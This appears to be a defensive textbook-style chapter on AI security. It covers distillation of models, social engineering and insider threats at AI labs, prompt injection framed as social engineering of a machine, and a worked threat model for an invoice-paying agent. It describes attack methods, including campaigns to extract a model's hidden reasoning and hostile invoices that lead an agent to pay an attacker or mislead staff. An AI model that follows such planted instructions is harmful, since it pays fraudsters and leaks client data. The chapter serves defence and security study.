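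The argument for calling unauthorised distillation competition starts with how common distillation is. In Senate testimony in April, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) said that it is "not inherently nefarious", noting that Google distils its larger Gemini models into the cheaper Flash series and that academics often distil companies' models for research. The American developer Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the early training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune (2026). Manufacturers in other industries routinely buy their rivals' products and study them. These examples show that the technique is legitimate, but they don't excuse a company that uses it without permission, because Google owns the models it distils and Moonshot publishes its models for others to use.

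The alleged campaigns combine different acts, so no single word describes them all. Paying with a stolen card is fraud, whatever the buyer does with the answers. Tricking a service into revealing hidden reasoning is an attack in the usual security sense and falls under information disclosure in STRIDE. Using answers from an honestly opened account to train a rival model, against the seller's terms, is a breach of contract.

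A developer can include all of these in its threat model without settling the legal question, because each could take away the advantage it paid to create. The legal classification matters more to governments, which have to choose a remedy. After Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba in June, Fortune (2026) reported renewed interest in the Remote Access Security Act, a US bill that would restrict foreign access to sensitive American technology through cloud services. Such a law could apply even to a foreign company that had paid for all its use of a model.

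### Defences and their cost to honest users

A rate limit caps how much one account can use a service. It would constrain a campaign like Alibaba's, where each account averaged roughly 850 exchanges a day at the peak. But Anthropic also describes Moonshot sending almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts over ten days, an average of fewer than six per account per day. An employee at the accounting firm might easily send more. Any limit low enough to stop Moonshot's accounts would make the service useless to ordinary customers.

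Developers therefore also look for accounts that act together. Anthropic uses account metadata and signs of irregular activity to link accounts to a proxy network, then tries to identify the organisation behind it. Banning accounts piecemeal is less effective, since Alibaba quickly moved to a second pool of accounts when Anthropic banned the first. The US agencies advise developers to watch for new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage, though an honest start-up that connects a busy product on its first day may show a similar pattern. The agencies also advise developers to share what they find with other model providers and cloud companies, but this lets more companies learn how customers use AI.

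Identity checks make it harder to open accounts in bulk. Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when its systems detect signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. These checks burden honest people who lack suitable documents or do not want to hand them over, while a proxy operator may already have a supply of false identities.

Hiding a model's reasoning makes its answers less useful for training a copy. Claude summarises its reasoning before responding, and Anthropic stops new API accounts from editing the earlier parts of a conversation that led to that reasoning. OpenAI's API drops the reasoning if a user edits an earlier message. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra.

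This is a large improvement, but distillers adapt, and they need only one technique that keeps working. One company sent Claude more than 12,000 requests that each tried a different technique, then used the few that worked in a larger campaign. At OpenAI's figure of a 0.2 per cent success rate, 12,000 attempts would produce about 24 successes. The real number could be much higher or lower, because that figure comes from a different model and set of attacks.

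O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need to see them. A model's written reasoning isn't always reliable, but it is often the first sign that an agent has stopped following its instructions. Someone who sees only a summary may notice the problem only after the agent has deleted a file. Hiding the reasoning therefore protects the developer's asset but makes the agent harder for customers to supervise.

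The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers, so that the data is less useful. This could do the most harm to a customer the developer wrongly suspects. The accounting firm will know if its account is blocked and can complain, but if the developer quietly makes the answers worse, the firm may put the errors in a client's tax return.

Stronger safeguards may also push distillers towards other models. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up trying to distil the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Fable model and switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's leading model, because Zhipu's staff judged that those models had weaker safeguards. Anthropic has observed no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. Withholding a model from the public deprives distillers of an easy source of answers, but it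 also prevents most honest users from using the model.

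## Social engineering of the people around an AI system

Social engineering means using deceit or pressure to get a person to give access, information or approval. Even if a developer keeps its most capable model away from the public, some of its staff need access to it, and an attacker who cannot open an account may try to deceive, pay or frighten someone who has one. Social engineering overlaps with insider threat, the risk from people with legitimate access, because an attacker can turn an honest employee into a spy.

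### How a deception works

Suppose an attacker has an employee's password, which leaked from another website years ago, but also needs the six-digit code sent to her phone to log in as her. The attacker phones the accounting firm late in the afternoon before a filing deadline, claiming to work for the company that supplies its AI assistant. After entering the password to trigger the code, the attacker warns the employee that the assistant will stop working overnight unless she reads the code out.

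The pretext is believable because the firm does use the assistant and codes do arrive by phone. The caller claims the supplier's authority, and the deadline discourages the employee from checking. The caller asks only for a small action that she performs several times a week for legitimate reasons. An investigation would expose the story, but she only has to believe it until she reads out the code.

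Extortion can start with a similarly small step. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe attackers who persuade someone to do a minor improper favour, then reveal that it was a serious breach and threaten to report them unless they keep helping.

### Phishing, phone calls and fake jobs

Phishing uses a false message or website to obtain a login or install malware. TechRadar's *Hackers use fake OpenAI, SpaceX, and Anthropic event invites* describes a campaign from November 2026 that advertised fake events, including an OpenAI Academy livestream. The sites promised gifts, such as a free ChatGPT Pro subscription, to visitors who logged in with a Microsoft or Google account. The attackers used a different method for each type of account, and both methods got past an ordinary second login step. Visitors who chose Google saw the real login page through a relay, which captured the password, the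 second login step and the cookie that keeps a browser logged in. Those who chose Microsoft approved the attacker's session by typing a code into Microsoft's genuine site.

Help desks are a natural target because their job is to let locked-out users back into their accounts. In September 2023, intruders reportedly got into the casino company MGM Resorts by phoning its help desk and posing as an employee. MGM put the cost at about $100 million.

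Software can also imitate a voice from a short recording, and prominent AI researchers have hours of recorded speech in podcasts and talks. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, an engineering firm, transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the chief financial officer and the other colleagues were all deepfakes.

Attackers can pose as recruiters or as job candidates. A fake recruiter can ask a researcher about current work, or send a "skills test" that contains malware. A fake candidate tries to get a job and the login that comes with it. In 2024 KnowBe4, a company that sells security training, disclosed that it had hired a North Korean who passed four video interviews and a background check. The check found nothing wrong because the stolen identity belonged to a real person, and the company noticed only when the new laptop began loading malware. Anthropic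 told investors in 2026 that people using false identities had applied to work there and that it expected more of them (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

Other approaches take months. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) quotes Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, who says these approaches rarely begin with a request for secrets. They may begin at a conference, over drinks or on a dating app. His warning signs include a relationship that moves unusually fast, repeated questions about sensitive business and requests to meet influential colleagues. By the time a security officer objects, the target may be too attached to listen.

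Attackers also target the people who work at AI companies. In October 2024, OpenAI reported that SweetSpecter, a group it suspected was based in China, had sent phishing emails to its employees' personal and corporate addresses. The sender posed as a ChatGPT user seeking help and attached a file containing malware. OpenAI said its security systems blocked the messages before they reached corporate inboxes.

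### Borrowed names: the TA419 campaign

On 1 October 2026, the security company Proofpoint reported that a hacking group it calls TA419 had posed as well-known figures in American AI policy. In February, the group wrote to a policy analyst at a US think tank, posing as a senior Anthropic employee and asking for feedback on military uses of Claude (Stan, 2026, *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*). From July, it sent emails as Lynne Parker, a former senior White House technology official, or Caroline Crebo-Rediker, a former State Department economist. Those emails invited experts to join a nonexistent AI policy panel or help with a Senate report on export controls.

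In its first messages, the group asked for nothing that a cautious expert would refuse. It later sent files carrying malware or tried to obtain passwords, to get into the experts' cloud accounts. *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials, Anthropic employee* (DiMolfetta, 2026) gives the same sequence. Policy experts receive requests for comment all the time, so an invitation is a better pretext than a warning about an expired password.

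Proofpoint linked the group to China through its malware, servers and choice of targets. This evidence suggests a likely sponsor but does not prove one, because hackers can share tools and rent servers. China has repeatedly denied American hacking allegations. The group approached fewer than ten people, and Proofpoint concluded that it wanted to learn how the United States makes AI policy, not to steal technology. A developer that lists only weights and code as its assets would leave this campaign out of its threat model, even though the attackers exploited its name.

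### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group known as TraderTraitor, according to The Record. Binance's investigation, which Futurism reported in November, described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that Binance's own AI tool was the only new element in the theft and that the other steps needed no AI. If Segal is right, the theft was a conventional confidence trick, except that the company had an AI tool for the thieves to take over. An internal AI tool holds logins and permissions, so an attacker who deceives one employee may gain the tool's access as well as that employee's.

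### Secrets that fit in one conversation

Elicitation means drawing out information in a conversation that seems innocent. At a conference dinner, a stranger might remark that a certain training method fails on large models, and a researcher who knows that it works might correct them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think AI researchers are especially vulnerable, because their field values open discussion and they may not know which details their employer considers secret. Even a remark that a method does not work can save a rival months of experiments.

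Know-how can take up far less data than weights. Some insights would fit into a 30-minute call, which at 150 words a minute is 4,500 words, or about 27 kilobytes of text. One terabyte of weights is about 37 million times as much. A developer can watch for large transfers out of its servers and cut them off, but it can't measure what its staff say in private conversations.

Listening devices, overheard calls and photographed whiteboards therefore threaten research insights far more than model weights. Attackers often use deception to get a device into the room. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a microphone inside, which the Americans did not find until 1952. In 2004 Australian agents posed as aid workers renovating government offices in East Timor and bugged the cabinet room during negotiations over oil.

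Some know-how is too detailed to reveal in conversation. A complete training pipeline, for example, can run to tens of thousands of lines of code. An attacker who wants that code, or the model weights, can still use social engineering to obtain a login and then copy the files.

### What RAND's experts concluded

Experts in RAND's 2026 study rated human-intelligence threats and weaknesses in a company's own staffing and procedures as highly feasible for attackers at every level from OC1 to OC5. Human intelligence was the highest-priority category of threat in the workshop discussions.

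Ten of the study's 20 participants attended its two-day workshop, and the other ten contributed in their own time. Participants filled in worksheets beforehand, and the researchers later interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. Three participants specialised in human-intelligence attacks, and only one was an AI researcher.

Twenty people are too few to produce precise scores, and they gave yes-or-no judgements about what an attacker could do without estimating how often anyone tries. The headline finding also covers routes that differ greatly in difficulty. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list social engineering and approaches to former employees as the human attacks that even an amateur could manage, but they describe placing a trained spy in a job as costly. A hobbyist with $1,000 can send a false invitation or question a former employee online, but cannot spend years preparing a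 candidate. The finding is best read as a claim that every attacker can use at least one human route.

That narrower claim is well supported. Participants from conventional cybersecurity and from intelligence disagreed about whether soundproof rooms and similar physical measures were worth the money, but they overwhelmingly agreed that insiders and human spying were primary risks. Their agreement is stronger evidence because it did not come only from former spies.

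### Insiders: Ding and the conference-room recorder

Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, already had legitimate access to the trade secrets he stole, so nobody needed to trick him. Prosecutors said he had worked at Google for three years before the thefts began. According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), trial evidence showed that he uploaded more than 2,000 pages to a personal Google cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. He negotiated to become technology chief of a Chinese start-up that was courting him, then founded his own company and told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

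A colleague may have helped Ding without knowing why he wanted the help. The original indictment alleged that another employee scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China, making him appear to be at work. Colleagues often do each other small favours like this, and a security team that looks only at computer logs will miss them.

Only Ding's trade-secret convictions still stand, and he is appealing them. His case is therefore evidence of what an insider can take, but not evidence that a government directed him. The October sanctions restrict American investment in his company, in a Beijing firm that backs start-ups and in three of that firm's affiliates.

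The OpenAI recorder case involves stronger allegations of a foreign connection, but no court has yet tested them. The engineer had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. According to the US Department of Justice, staff found the device about two days after it was installed, its contents were encrypted, and security cameras had filmed him near the room on several dates. Prosecutors say he was in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, and ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) reports that he was arrested days before a one-way flight to Saudi Arabia. A Saudi military official allegedly bought the tickets on which the engineer's wife and infant son had left, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*.

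Researchers concluded from the case that AI companies need tighter limits on what staff can access, according to *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026). But OpenAI had already barred the engineer from the meetings in that room. If the allegation is true, he needed only a few minutes alone with the television. Tighter file permissions would not have prevented that, but a locked door or regular sweeps of the room for bugs might have.

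### Former intelligence officers in AI companies

AI companies have responded partly by hiring people who used to do this work for governments. Figures from the workforce data company Revelio Labs, which Ma cites, show that Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence functions by mid-November 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI hired 22, up from nine, and Nvidia hired 16. Most salaries were between $200,000 and $500,000.

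OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years runs its corporate security. Constantin reports that it has also put turnstiles and "tented spaces" around parts of its offices. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Some of Anthropic's recruits from the intelligence community fill "internal risk" roles, where they watch the company's own employees.

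Insider-risk investigation has become more specialised. In early 2024 OpenAI asked for three years' experience in an insider-risk investigator, but in its latest advertisement for a senior investigator it asks for eight years and a US security clearance, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026). The investigator pieces together access logs, forensic evidence and interviews, and works with the legal and personnel departments. The article also describes security officers' advice to examine employees' social contacts and finances, and even to use lie detectors, which US law bars most private employers from requiring. It adds that security teams usually have no veto over executives, who know the most and are the hardest to question.

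Hiring figures measure effort but are little evidence of results. In December, EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* put both companies at or just below level three of a five-level security scale. On RAND's scale, level three is meant to withstand insiders and criminal groups.

### Is prompt injection social engineering of a machine?

OpenAI has described prompt injection as a type of social engineering aimed at conversational AI. The EchoLeak email read like a routine business request, and some of the attacks that Nasr and colleagues collected used an invented company policy to justify a harmful step. As in social engineering of people, the target acts on a message without establishing who sent it or whether the sender had the right to ask, although the circumstances of the attacks differ.

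| | Deceiving a person | Deceiving a model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | A few, before the target grows suspicious or warns colleagues | Possibly thousands, and the model usually remembers none of them |
| Rehearsal | The attacker cannot practise on the same person | The attacker can practise on the same model through a separate account |
| Reuse | The story has to fit one person's job and habits | Text that works at one firm may work at every firm with the same product |
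| Checking | The person can phone back or ask a colleague | The model can use only the checks its designers provided |
| Repair | Training reaches people slowly and unevenly | The developer can update every copy at once |

People who see prompt injection as social engineering tend to treat an AI assistant like a helpful but gullible new employee. They limit what it can do alone and require a second opinion on anything unusual. David C sees the model as a confusable deputy with no internal line between instructions and data, which makes the problem one of software design. Engineers who share this view look for a design in which hostile text cannot trigger a harmful action, as they did for databases.

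Comparing a model to an employee helps in choosing controls, but it can make a low error rate look safer than it is. If a clerk and a model each fall for one false message in 1,000, a clerk who receives ten a year has about a 1 per cent chance of falling for at least one in that year, while a model that faces 1,000 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance. A firm can accept the clerk's error rate, but for the model it needs limits that still hold when the model is deceived.

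An attacker can also combine the two kinds of deception. A hostile letter might cause the accounting firm's assistant to report that a client has confirmed new bank details. The employee may believe the assistant even though she would doubt a stranger who told her the same thing.

### Controls that work when the deception succeeds

The best-supported technical control is a passkey or physical security key, which leaves the employee with no password or code to give away. It holds a secret that responds only to the genuine website's address, so an attacker can't capture a usable login through a look-alike page or a relay. Google told the journalist Brian Krebs in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since it began requiring physical keys in early 2017. This is Google's own claim, with no comparison group, but it fits the way the keys work.

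Such keys would have defeated the relay in the fake-event campaign. They might not have defeated its other method, in which the victim logged in at Microsoft's real site and approved the attacker's session there. Companies can switch off that kind of login where nobody needs it. They must also protect the process for replacing lost keys, because an attacker could otherwise persuade the help desk to issue a new one.

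Confirming a request through a second channel means checking it using contact details the recipient already had. An expert who phoned Lynne Parker at a known number would have learned that the policy panel did not exist. The method works even against a perfect copy of a voice, because the attacker does not control the real person's phone. It fails when employees are afraid to delay a senior colleague, so it works better as a fixed rule for payments and account resets than when left to employees' judgement.

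Two-person approval adds protection only if the second person checks independently. If each approver has a 10 per cent chance of believing a false request, the chance that both believe it is 1 per cent when they check independently. If the second approver trusts the first, that chance stays close to 10 per cent. In the October attack on LiteLLM, the attacker used stolen tokens to act as both people.

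Vetting can expose a false CV or an undeclared employer, but it missed KnowBe4's recruit, and no check at hiring could have found a plan that Ding formed years later. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore combine screening of new staff with monitoring for unusual behaviour and a structured exit procedure. At their higher levels, they also divide secrets into compartments so that no employee can give away everything.

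Training has the weakest measured effect. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, describes a randomised trial in which more than 19,500 employees of a large healthcare organisation received ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months. Training lowered the failure rate by less than 2 percentage points, and most trained employees spent very little time on the material. Suppose training cuts each person's chance of falling for a message from 10 per cent to 8.3. If all twelve people at the accounting firm receive the message, the chance that at least one falls for it drops from 72 per cent to 65. Training may still be worthwhile if it teaches people to report suspicious messages quickly, which click counts do not measure.

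### The cost of suspicion

Two days after the Justice Department announced the OpenAI arrest, a conservative American blog published *How Many Foreign Workers at US AI Firms Are Spies?* (Sexton, 2026). The headline turns one criminal charge into a question about a whole group. Much of the staff at American AI companies comes from abroad, so suspicion of this kind falls on many innocent people.

Nationality can matter, because a government can threaten relatives who live under its control or appeal to an employee's loyalty. Anthropic has warned investors that states might put pressure on its staff. But nationality is a poor test of who will give in. Ana Montes and Robert Hanssen, two of the spies RAND cites as examples, were American citizens working for American agencies. Montes acted out of ideology and Hanssen for money. TA419 impersonated Americans with distinguished careers, so an employee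 who was wary only of foreigners would have had no reason to hesitate.

Screening is also unreliable when spies are rare. Imagine a company of 5,000 people that includes five spies, and a screening method that flags 90 per cent of spies and 5 per cent of everyone else. It would flag four or five spies and about 250 innocent people. If the company dismissed everyone flagged, it would lose far more innocent employees than spies.

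The US government has some experience of this problem. In 2022 the Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage, after critics complained that it had cast suspicion on scientists of Chinese descent. The department defended the prosecutions but accepted that the programme had created a harmful perception of bias.

Suspicion of employees can also weaken security. A researcher threatened by a foreign official is the person best placed to warn the company, but is less likely to do so if admitting it could end their career. Rules that apply to everyone with the same access, such as second-channel checks and download limits, avoid singling anyone out and also cover employees nobody suspects.

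## A threat model worked through for an AI agent

Rules that apply to every employee with the same access can also apply to software. When choosing rules for an AI agent, its owner has to consider hostile letters, tampered tools and deceived employees together, because a single theft may involve all three. Suppose the accounting firm replaces its assistant with an agent that reads staff email, searches the firm's files, sends messages and pays invoices of up to $1,000 without approval. A threat model for this agent starts with Shostack's first two questions: what the firm is working on, and what can go wrong.

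### What the firm is working on

Data moves through the system in six steps:

1. Email from clients, suppliers and strangers arrives in the staff mailboxes, where the agent reads it.
2. Employees type requests to the agent in a chat window.
3. For each task, the agent's software searches the mailboxes and shared folders. The folders hold client records, past invoices and a list of approved suppliers with their bank details.
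4. The software adds its standing instructions and sends everything as one prompt to a model on the provider's servers.
5. The software passes any tool request in the model's answer to the mail, chat or payment tool, all of which the firm bought from an outside company.
6. The payment tool tells the firm's bank to pay, and the software adds an entry to a log.

To save work, the firm also lets the agent add new suppliers to the approved list.

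Trust boundaries separate the agent from employees, the people it writes to, and the bank. Others separate the internet from the mailboxes, stored text from the prompt, and the firm from its AI suppliers. The boundary around the prompt is the easiest to overlook. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* calls prompt assembly a "first-class security boundary", because assumptions about which text to trust build up there unnoticed.

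A more conventional diagram could mislead the accounting firm. A worked example in the textbook chapter *AI Threats* (No Starch Press) puts the user's browser in a low-trust zone and the databases and model in a high-trust zone, where defenders can reasonably assume that the data is accurate. The firm can't assume this, because its mailboxes and folders are full of letters from strangers. It needs to know who wrote each piece of text as well as where it is stored.

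### What can go wrong

The firm's assets are the money in its payment account, its client and payroll records, an accurate supplier list, a reliable log, the agent's ability to work before a filing deadline, and the reputation attached to its outgoing messages. Microsoft warns that teams often under-protect abstract assets such as users' trust, and suggests asking what the system should never do. This firm might decide that the agent should never send a tax return to an address the client has never used.

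The most likely attacker is a fraudster who sends the same false invoice to thousands of firms, an OC1 operation on RAND's scale. A criminal group that studied this firm would probably want client records more than payments of $1,000. The departing partner has a login and knows which suppliers the firm pays. Someone who broke into the company that makes the payment tool could reach the firm without having heard of it. An intelligence service would be unlikely to bother with the invoices, but might want the client records if one of the clients was a defence contractor.

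Applying STRIDE at each boundary gives nine threats.

| Boundary | STRIDE category | What could go wrong | Likely attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet and mailboxes | Spoofing | An invoice arrives in a real supplier's name with a different bank account | Fraudster |
| Stored text and prompt | Elevation of privilege, at a stretch | Text in an invoice makes the agent add the sender to the supplier list and pay | Fraudster with access to the same product |
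| Stored text and prompt | Tampering | Somebody changes an account number in the supplier list | Departing partner |
| Employees and agent | Elevation of privilege | A temporary worker asks for the payroll file, which the agent can open and she cannot | Curious employee |
| Firm and AI suppliers | Information disclosure | An intruder at the model's provider reads client records in stored prompts | Criminal group or intelligence service |
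| Firm and AI suppliers | Tampering | An update to the payment tool diverts some payments | Intruder at the tool's maker |
| Agent and recipients | Information disclosure | The agent emails a client's tax return to a stranger | Criminal group |
| Agent and bank | Repudiation | The log names only the agent, so the employee who requested a payment can deny it | Dishonest employee |
| Agent and bank | Denial of service | A flood of false invoices keeps the agent busy, and real suppliers go unpaid | Extortionist |

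### An attack tree for a false invoice

The table lists the threats, and an attack tree for "the firm pays a false invoice" shows how an attacker might choose between them. All the costs here are invented.

To succeed, the attacker needs both of these:

1. A bank account under a false name: $300
2. A payment into it, by any one of these routes:
   - Deceive the agent: $200 (learn what the firm's invoices look like, $50; write a hostile invoice and test it on the same product, $150)
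   - Deceive an employee: $450 (study the firm, $100; forge an email and follow it with a phone call, $350)
   - Take over a supplier's mailbox and announce new bank details: $900 (buy a stolen login, $600; study past invoices, $300)
   - Bribe an employee: $5,000
   - Tamper with the payment tool at its maker: $40,000

As with Schneier's safe, we add the costs of steps that are all required and count only the cheapest option where there are alternatives. The whole attack therefore costs $300 + $200 = $500, half of what a single $1,000 payment brings in. Attacking the next firm costs less because the attacker can reuse the bank account and the wording.

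Suppose the firm closes the cheapest route by preventing the agent from editing the supplier list and making the payment tool reject any account not on it. According to the tree, the attacker would then deceive an employee into adding the account. This raises the attacker's total cost from $500 to $750, but the attack is still profitable.

An attack tree can identify the cheapest route only among those it includes. This one lists deceiving the agent and deceiving an employee as alternatives, and leaves out using the agent to deceive the employee. The agent can still write to employees, so a hostile invoice could make it report that a supplier has changed banks. An employee who trusts the agent may then update the list herself. If rewording the invoice costs another $50, the attack costs $550, only $50 more than before the firm's fix.

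If the firm then requires staff to phone a known number before changing any bank details, it closes this route, the forged email and the stolen mailbox. The bribe becomes the attacker's cheapest option. It costs $5,300 in all, so the attacker profits only if at least six payments go through, and the firm should therefore also consider limiting total payments.

Criminals will spend far more than this for a large enough return. No Starch Press describes a 2024 fraud against a mining company in which a criminal network set up a fake hotel, with a lobby and room service, to compromise its guests' computers over the Wi-Fi. The attackers later used the chief executive's mailbox to tell the finance chief to wire them millions of dollars. The operation probably cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A low payment limit gives such a group little reason to go after the firm's money, but it doesn't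 protect the client records.

### Where STRIDE strains

STRIDE is a poor fit for an attack in which someone uses the text of an invoice to persuade the agent to pay them. The closest category is elevation of privilege, but only if the analyst applies it to the sender, who gets the use of a payment tool that the firm never offered them. The agent itself uses only the rights the firm gave it. The attack need not involve spoofing, because the sender may have used their real name and address. It doesn't involve tampering either, because the firm invites suppliers to send invoices and nobody has altered the agent, its instructions or the firm's files without permission.

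The result of the attack, whether a false payment or a leaked file, is easy to classify, but the cause is harder. This matters because STRIDE is meant to help people find threats. Although a team that already knows about prompt injection will put it in one of the six categories, a team that relies on the categories to find threats may ask whether anyone could impersonate or alter the agent, answer no, and miss the attack.

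Even specialists classify prompt injection inconsistently. Sophos, a security company that applied the original six categories to AI, lists it under spoofing and tampering in its table but under spoofing and information disclosure in its text.

### Three ways to amend the method

*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) keeps the six STRIDE categories and gives each a meaning specific to AI. Spoofing means impersonating a model, as when a fake service offers free access and records what users type. Tampering means poisoning data or models. Repudiation means losing the records that trace an output to its source, and information disclosure means recovering training data through repeated queries. Denial of service means exhausting expensive computing power. Elevation of privilege becomes "alignment bypass", in which an attacker gets past a model's safety training, and this category includes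 prompt injection.

STRIDE-AI's new meanings suggest threats that the firm might have missed, but they are narrower than the original ones. A forged invoice and an altered supplier list are obvious threats under the original categories but have no clear place in the new table. The hostile invoice does not fit well under alignment bypass either, because safety training does not teach a model to refuse to pay bills. The firm would do better to use STRIDE-AI alongside the original list than to replace it.

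*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) keeps the six categories and adds a seventh, A, for attacks specific to AI agents. The new category covers prompt injection, poisoned context, unsafe use of tools and interference with a model's reasoning. This is the simplest fix, because it makes every team consider the hostile invoice. Unlike the other categories, A isn't defined by the security property that the attacker violates, so an agent tricked into emailing a tax return belongs under both A and information disclosure.

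MAESTRO divides the system into layers and lists threats for each. *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) described the original version, which has seven layers: the model, data operations, the framework that runs the agent, infrastructure, monitoring, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem of agents and users. The analyst goes through each layer and then looks for attacks that cross several. In Huang's example, an intruder breaks into the infrastructure and plants data in the agent's store, which corrupts the next update of the model. At the accounting firm, a hostile invoice enters through data operations, triggers a tool request in the agent framework and causes a payment outside the firm.

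STRIDE is known to handle failures of the whole system poorly, and looking across layers addresses this weakness. Huang overstates the case for a new framework by saying that STRIDE lacks the scope to cover data poisoning, which Sophos classifies under STRIDE's tampering category. The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released for open peer review in June, expands MAESTRO to ten layers in three domains. It compares a compromised agent to an insider with legitimate credentials who works at machine speed.

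### What the catalogues supply

Other publications list known attacks and leave the choice of method to the reader. MITRE ATLAS, a public knowledge base run by the American non-profit MITRE, groups attackers' techniques by tactic, meaning the aim they serve, such as gaining access or stealing data. Its 2026 edition has entries for direct and indirect prompt injection, poisoned tools and poisoned agent memory, according to *SoK* (2026), a study of prompt injection. The security company Zenity worked with MITRE on an entry for stealing data through an agent's own tools, for instance by making the agent send an email. The tampered payment tool in the firm's table matches the technique defined in MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning*, in which attackers alter a tool the agent already uses so that they can keep influencing the agent.

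ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines a technique as "feasible" if it has been shown to work in research, "demonstrated" if it has been effective in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. A small firm could use these grades to deal first with the techniques criminals already use.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026), a MITRE research group, used the catalogue to map attacks on the OpenClaw agent and find chokepoints, which are techniques that attackers rely on. A defence at a chokepoint can stop several attacks at once.

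The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning separates systems that predict from systems that generate, and classifies attacks by the stage of the model's life at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. For generative AI, the attacker's goals are to make the system unavailable, corrupt its behaviour, extract private information or use it for a forbidden purpose. The taxonomy's definitions help analysts use terms such as "poisoning" consistently, but it gives no procedure for examining a particular system.

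OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, publishes short lists of the most important risks. Prompt injection is first in the 2025 edition of its Top 10 for language-model applications, which also includes excessive agency, where a system has more power than its task needs. OWASP released the 2026 edition of a separate Top 10 for agents on 9 December 2025, according to *Skill or Threat?* (2026). The first risk on that list is the hijacking of an agent's goal, and the list also includes the exploitation of people's trust in agents. The firm could have used it to find the attack missing from its attack tree, where the agent misleads an employee about a supplier's bank.

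### What the evaluations measured

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tested STRIDE-AI on one chatbot that used the small Llama-3-8b model to read customers' emails in a sandbox. They wrote 50 hostile prompts and ran each three times. After using STRIDE-AI to identify prompt injection as a critical risk, they stripped formatting from retrieved documents and put tags around the emails. The share of successful attacks fell from 80 to 15 per cent. The published figures look rounded, since each type of attack had 30 trials and 15 per cent of 30 is 4.5.

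This experiment tests the two defences more than the method that led to them, since an engineer who had read any article on prompt injection might have tried the same tags without using that method. The experiment also used a fixed list of prompts, and defences of this type had already failed against Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks.

ASTRIDE includes software that reads a system diagram and writes the threat model. Bandara and colleagues trained its image-reading models on about 1,200 computer-generated examples and showed that two of the models spotted more threats afterwards. They claim a significant gain in accuracy, but don't report how many of the listed threats were real or how many real threats the software missed. The training curves show signs of overfitting, so the models may have learned the examples too closely to handle new diagrams well.

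Huang's original account of MAESTRO reports no evaluation. Others have since used the framework. For example, *Securing Agentic AI* (Zambare, Thanikella and Liu, 2025) applies it to a prototype agent that monitors networks. Such examples show that people can follow the method, but not that it finds more threats than STRIDE would.

*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared three threat modelling methods designed for AI on a real system, a small company's software that reads customers' emails and writes market reports. The system had 27 data flows, and three of its ten processes used language models. The methods found noticeably different threats, and all three gave limited help with software supply chains and the people who use the system. The cases of LiteLLM's users and the firm's deceived employee would fall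 in these two weak areas.

One research team applied all three methods and got different results, so the choice of method evidently matters. Research on the AI-specific methods has barely begun to examine whether two analysts using the same method would agree. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz admit that their scores rely heavily on the analyst's judgement and leave a test with several assessors to future work. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cite an earlier study of the original STRIDE by Scandariato and others, which found the method fairly slow and prone to missing threats.

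### Threat models written by AI

Threat modelling is slow and misses threats, so a language model that can list many in seconds could help. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested eight small open models on the easier task of sorting six known threats to 5G phone networks into STRIDE categories. In single runs, the best configuration found 11 of the 14 correct labels and added seven wrong ones, scoring 68.75 per cent on a measure that penalises both missed and wrong labels. Assigning all six categories to every threat would have scored 56 per cent, and only three of the 26 configurations beat that.

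Pourhanifeh and colleagues conclude that such models are not reliable enough for threat modelling. The conclusion holds for what they tested, but their largest model had 8 billion parameters, so the study provides very little evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

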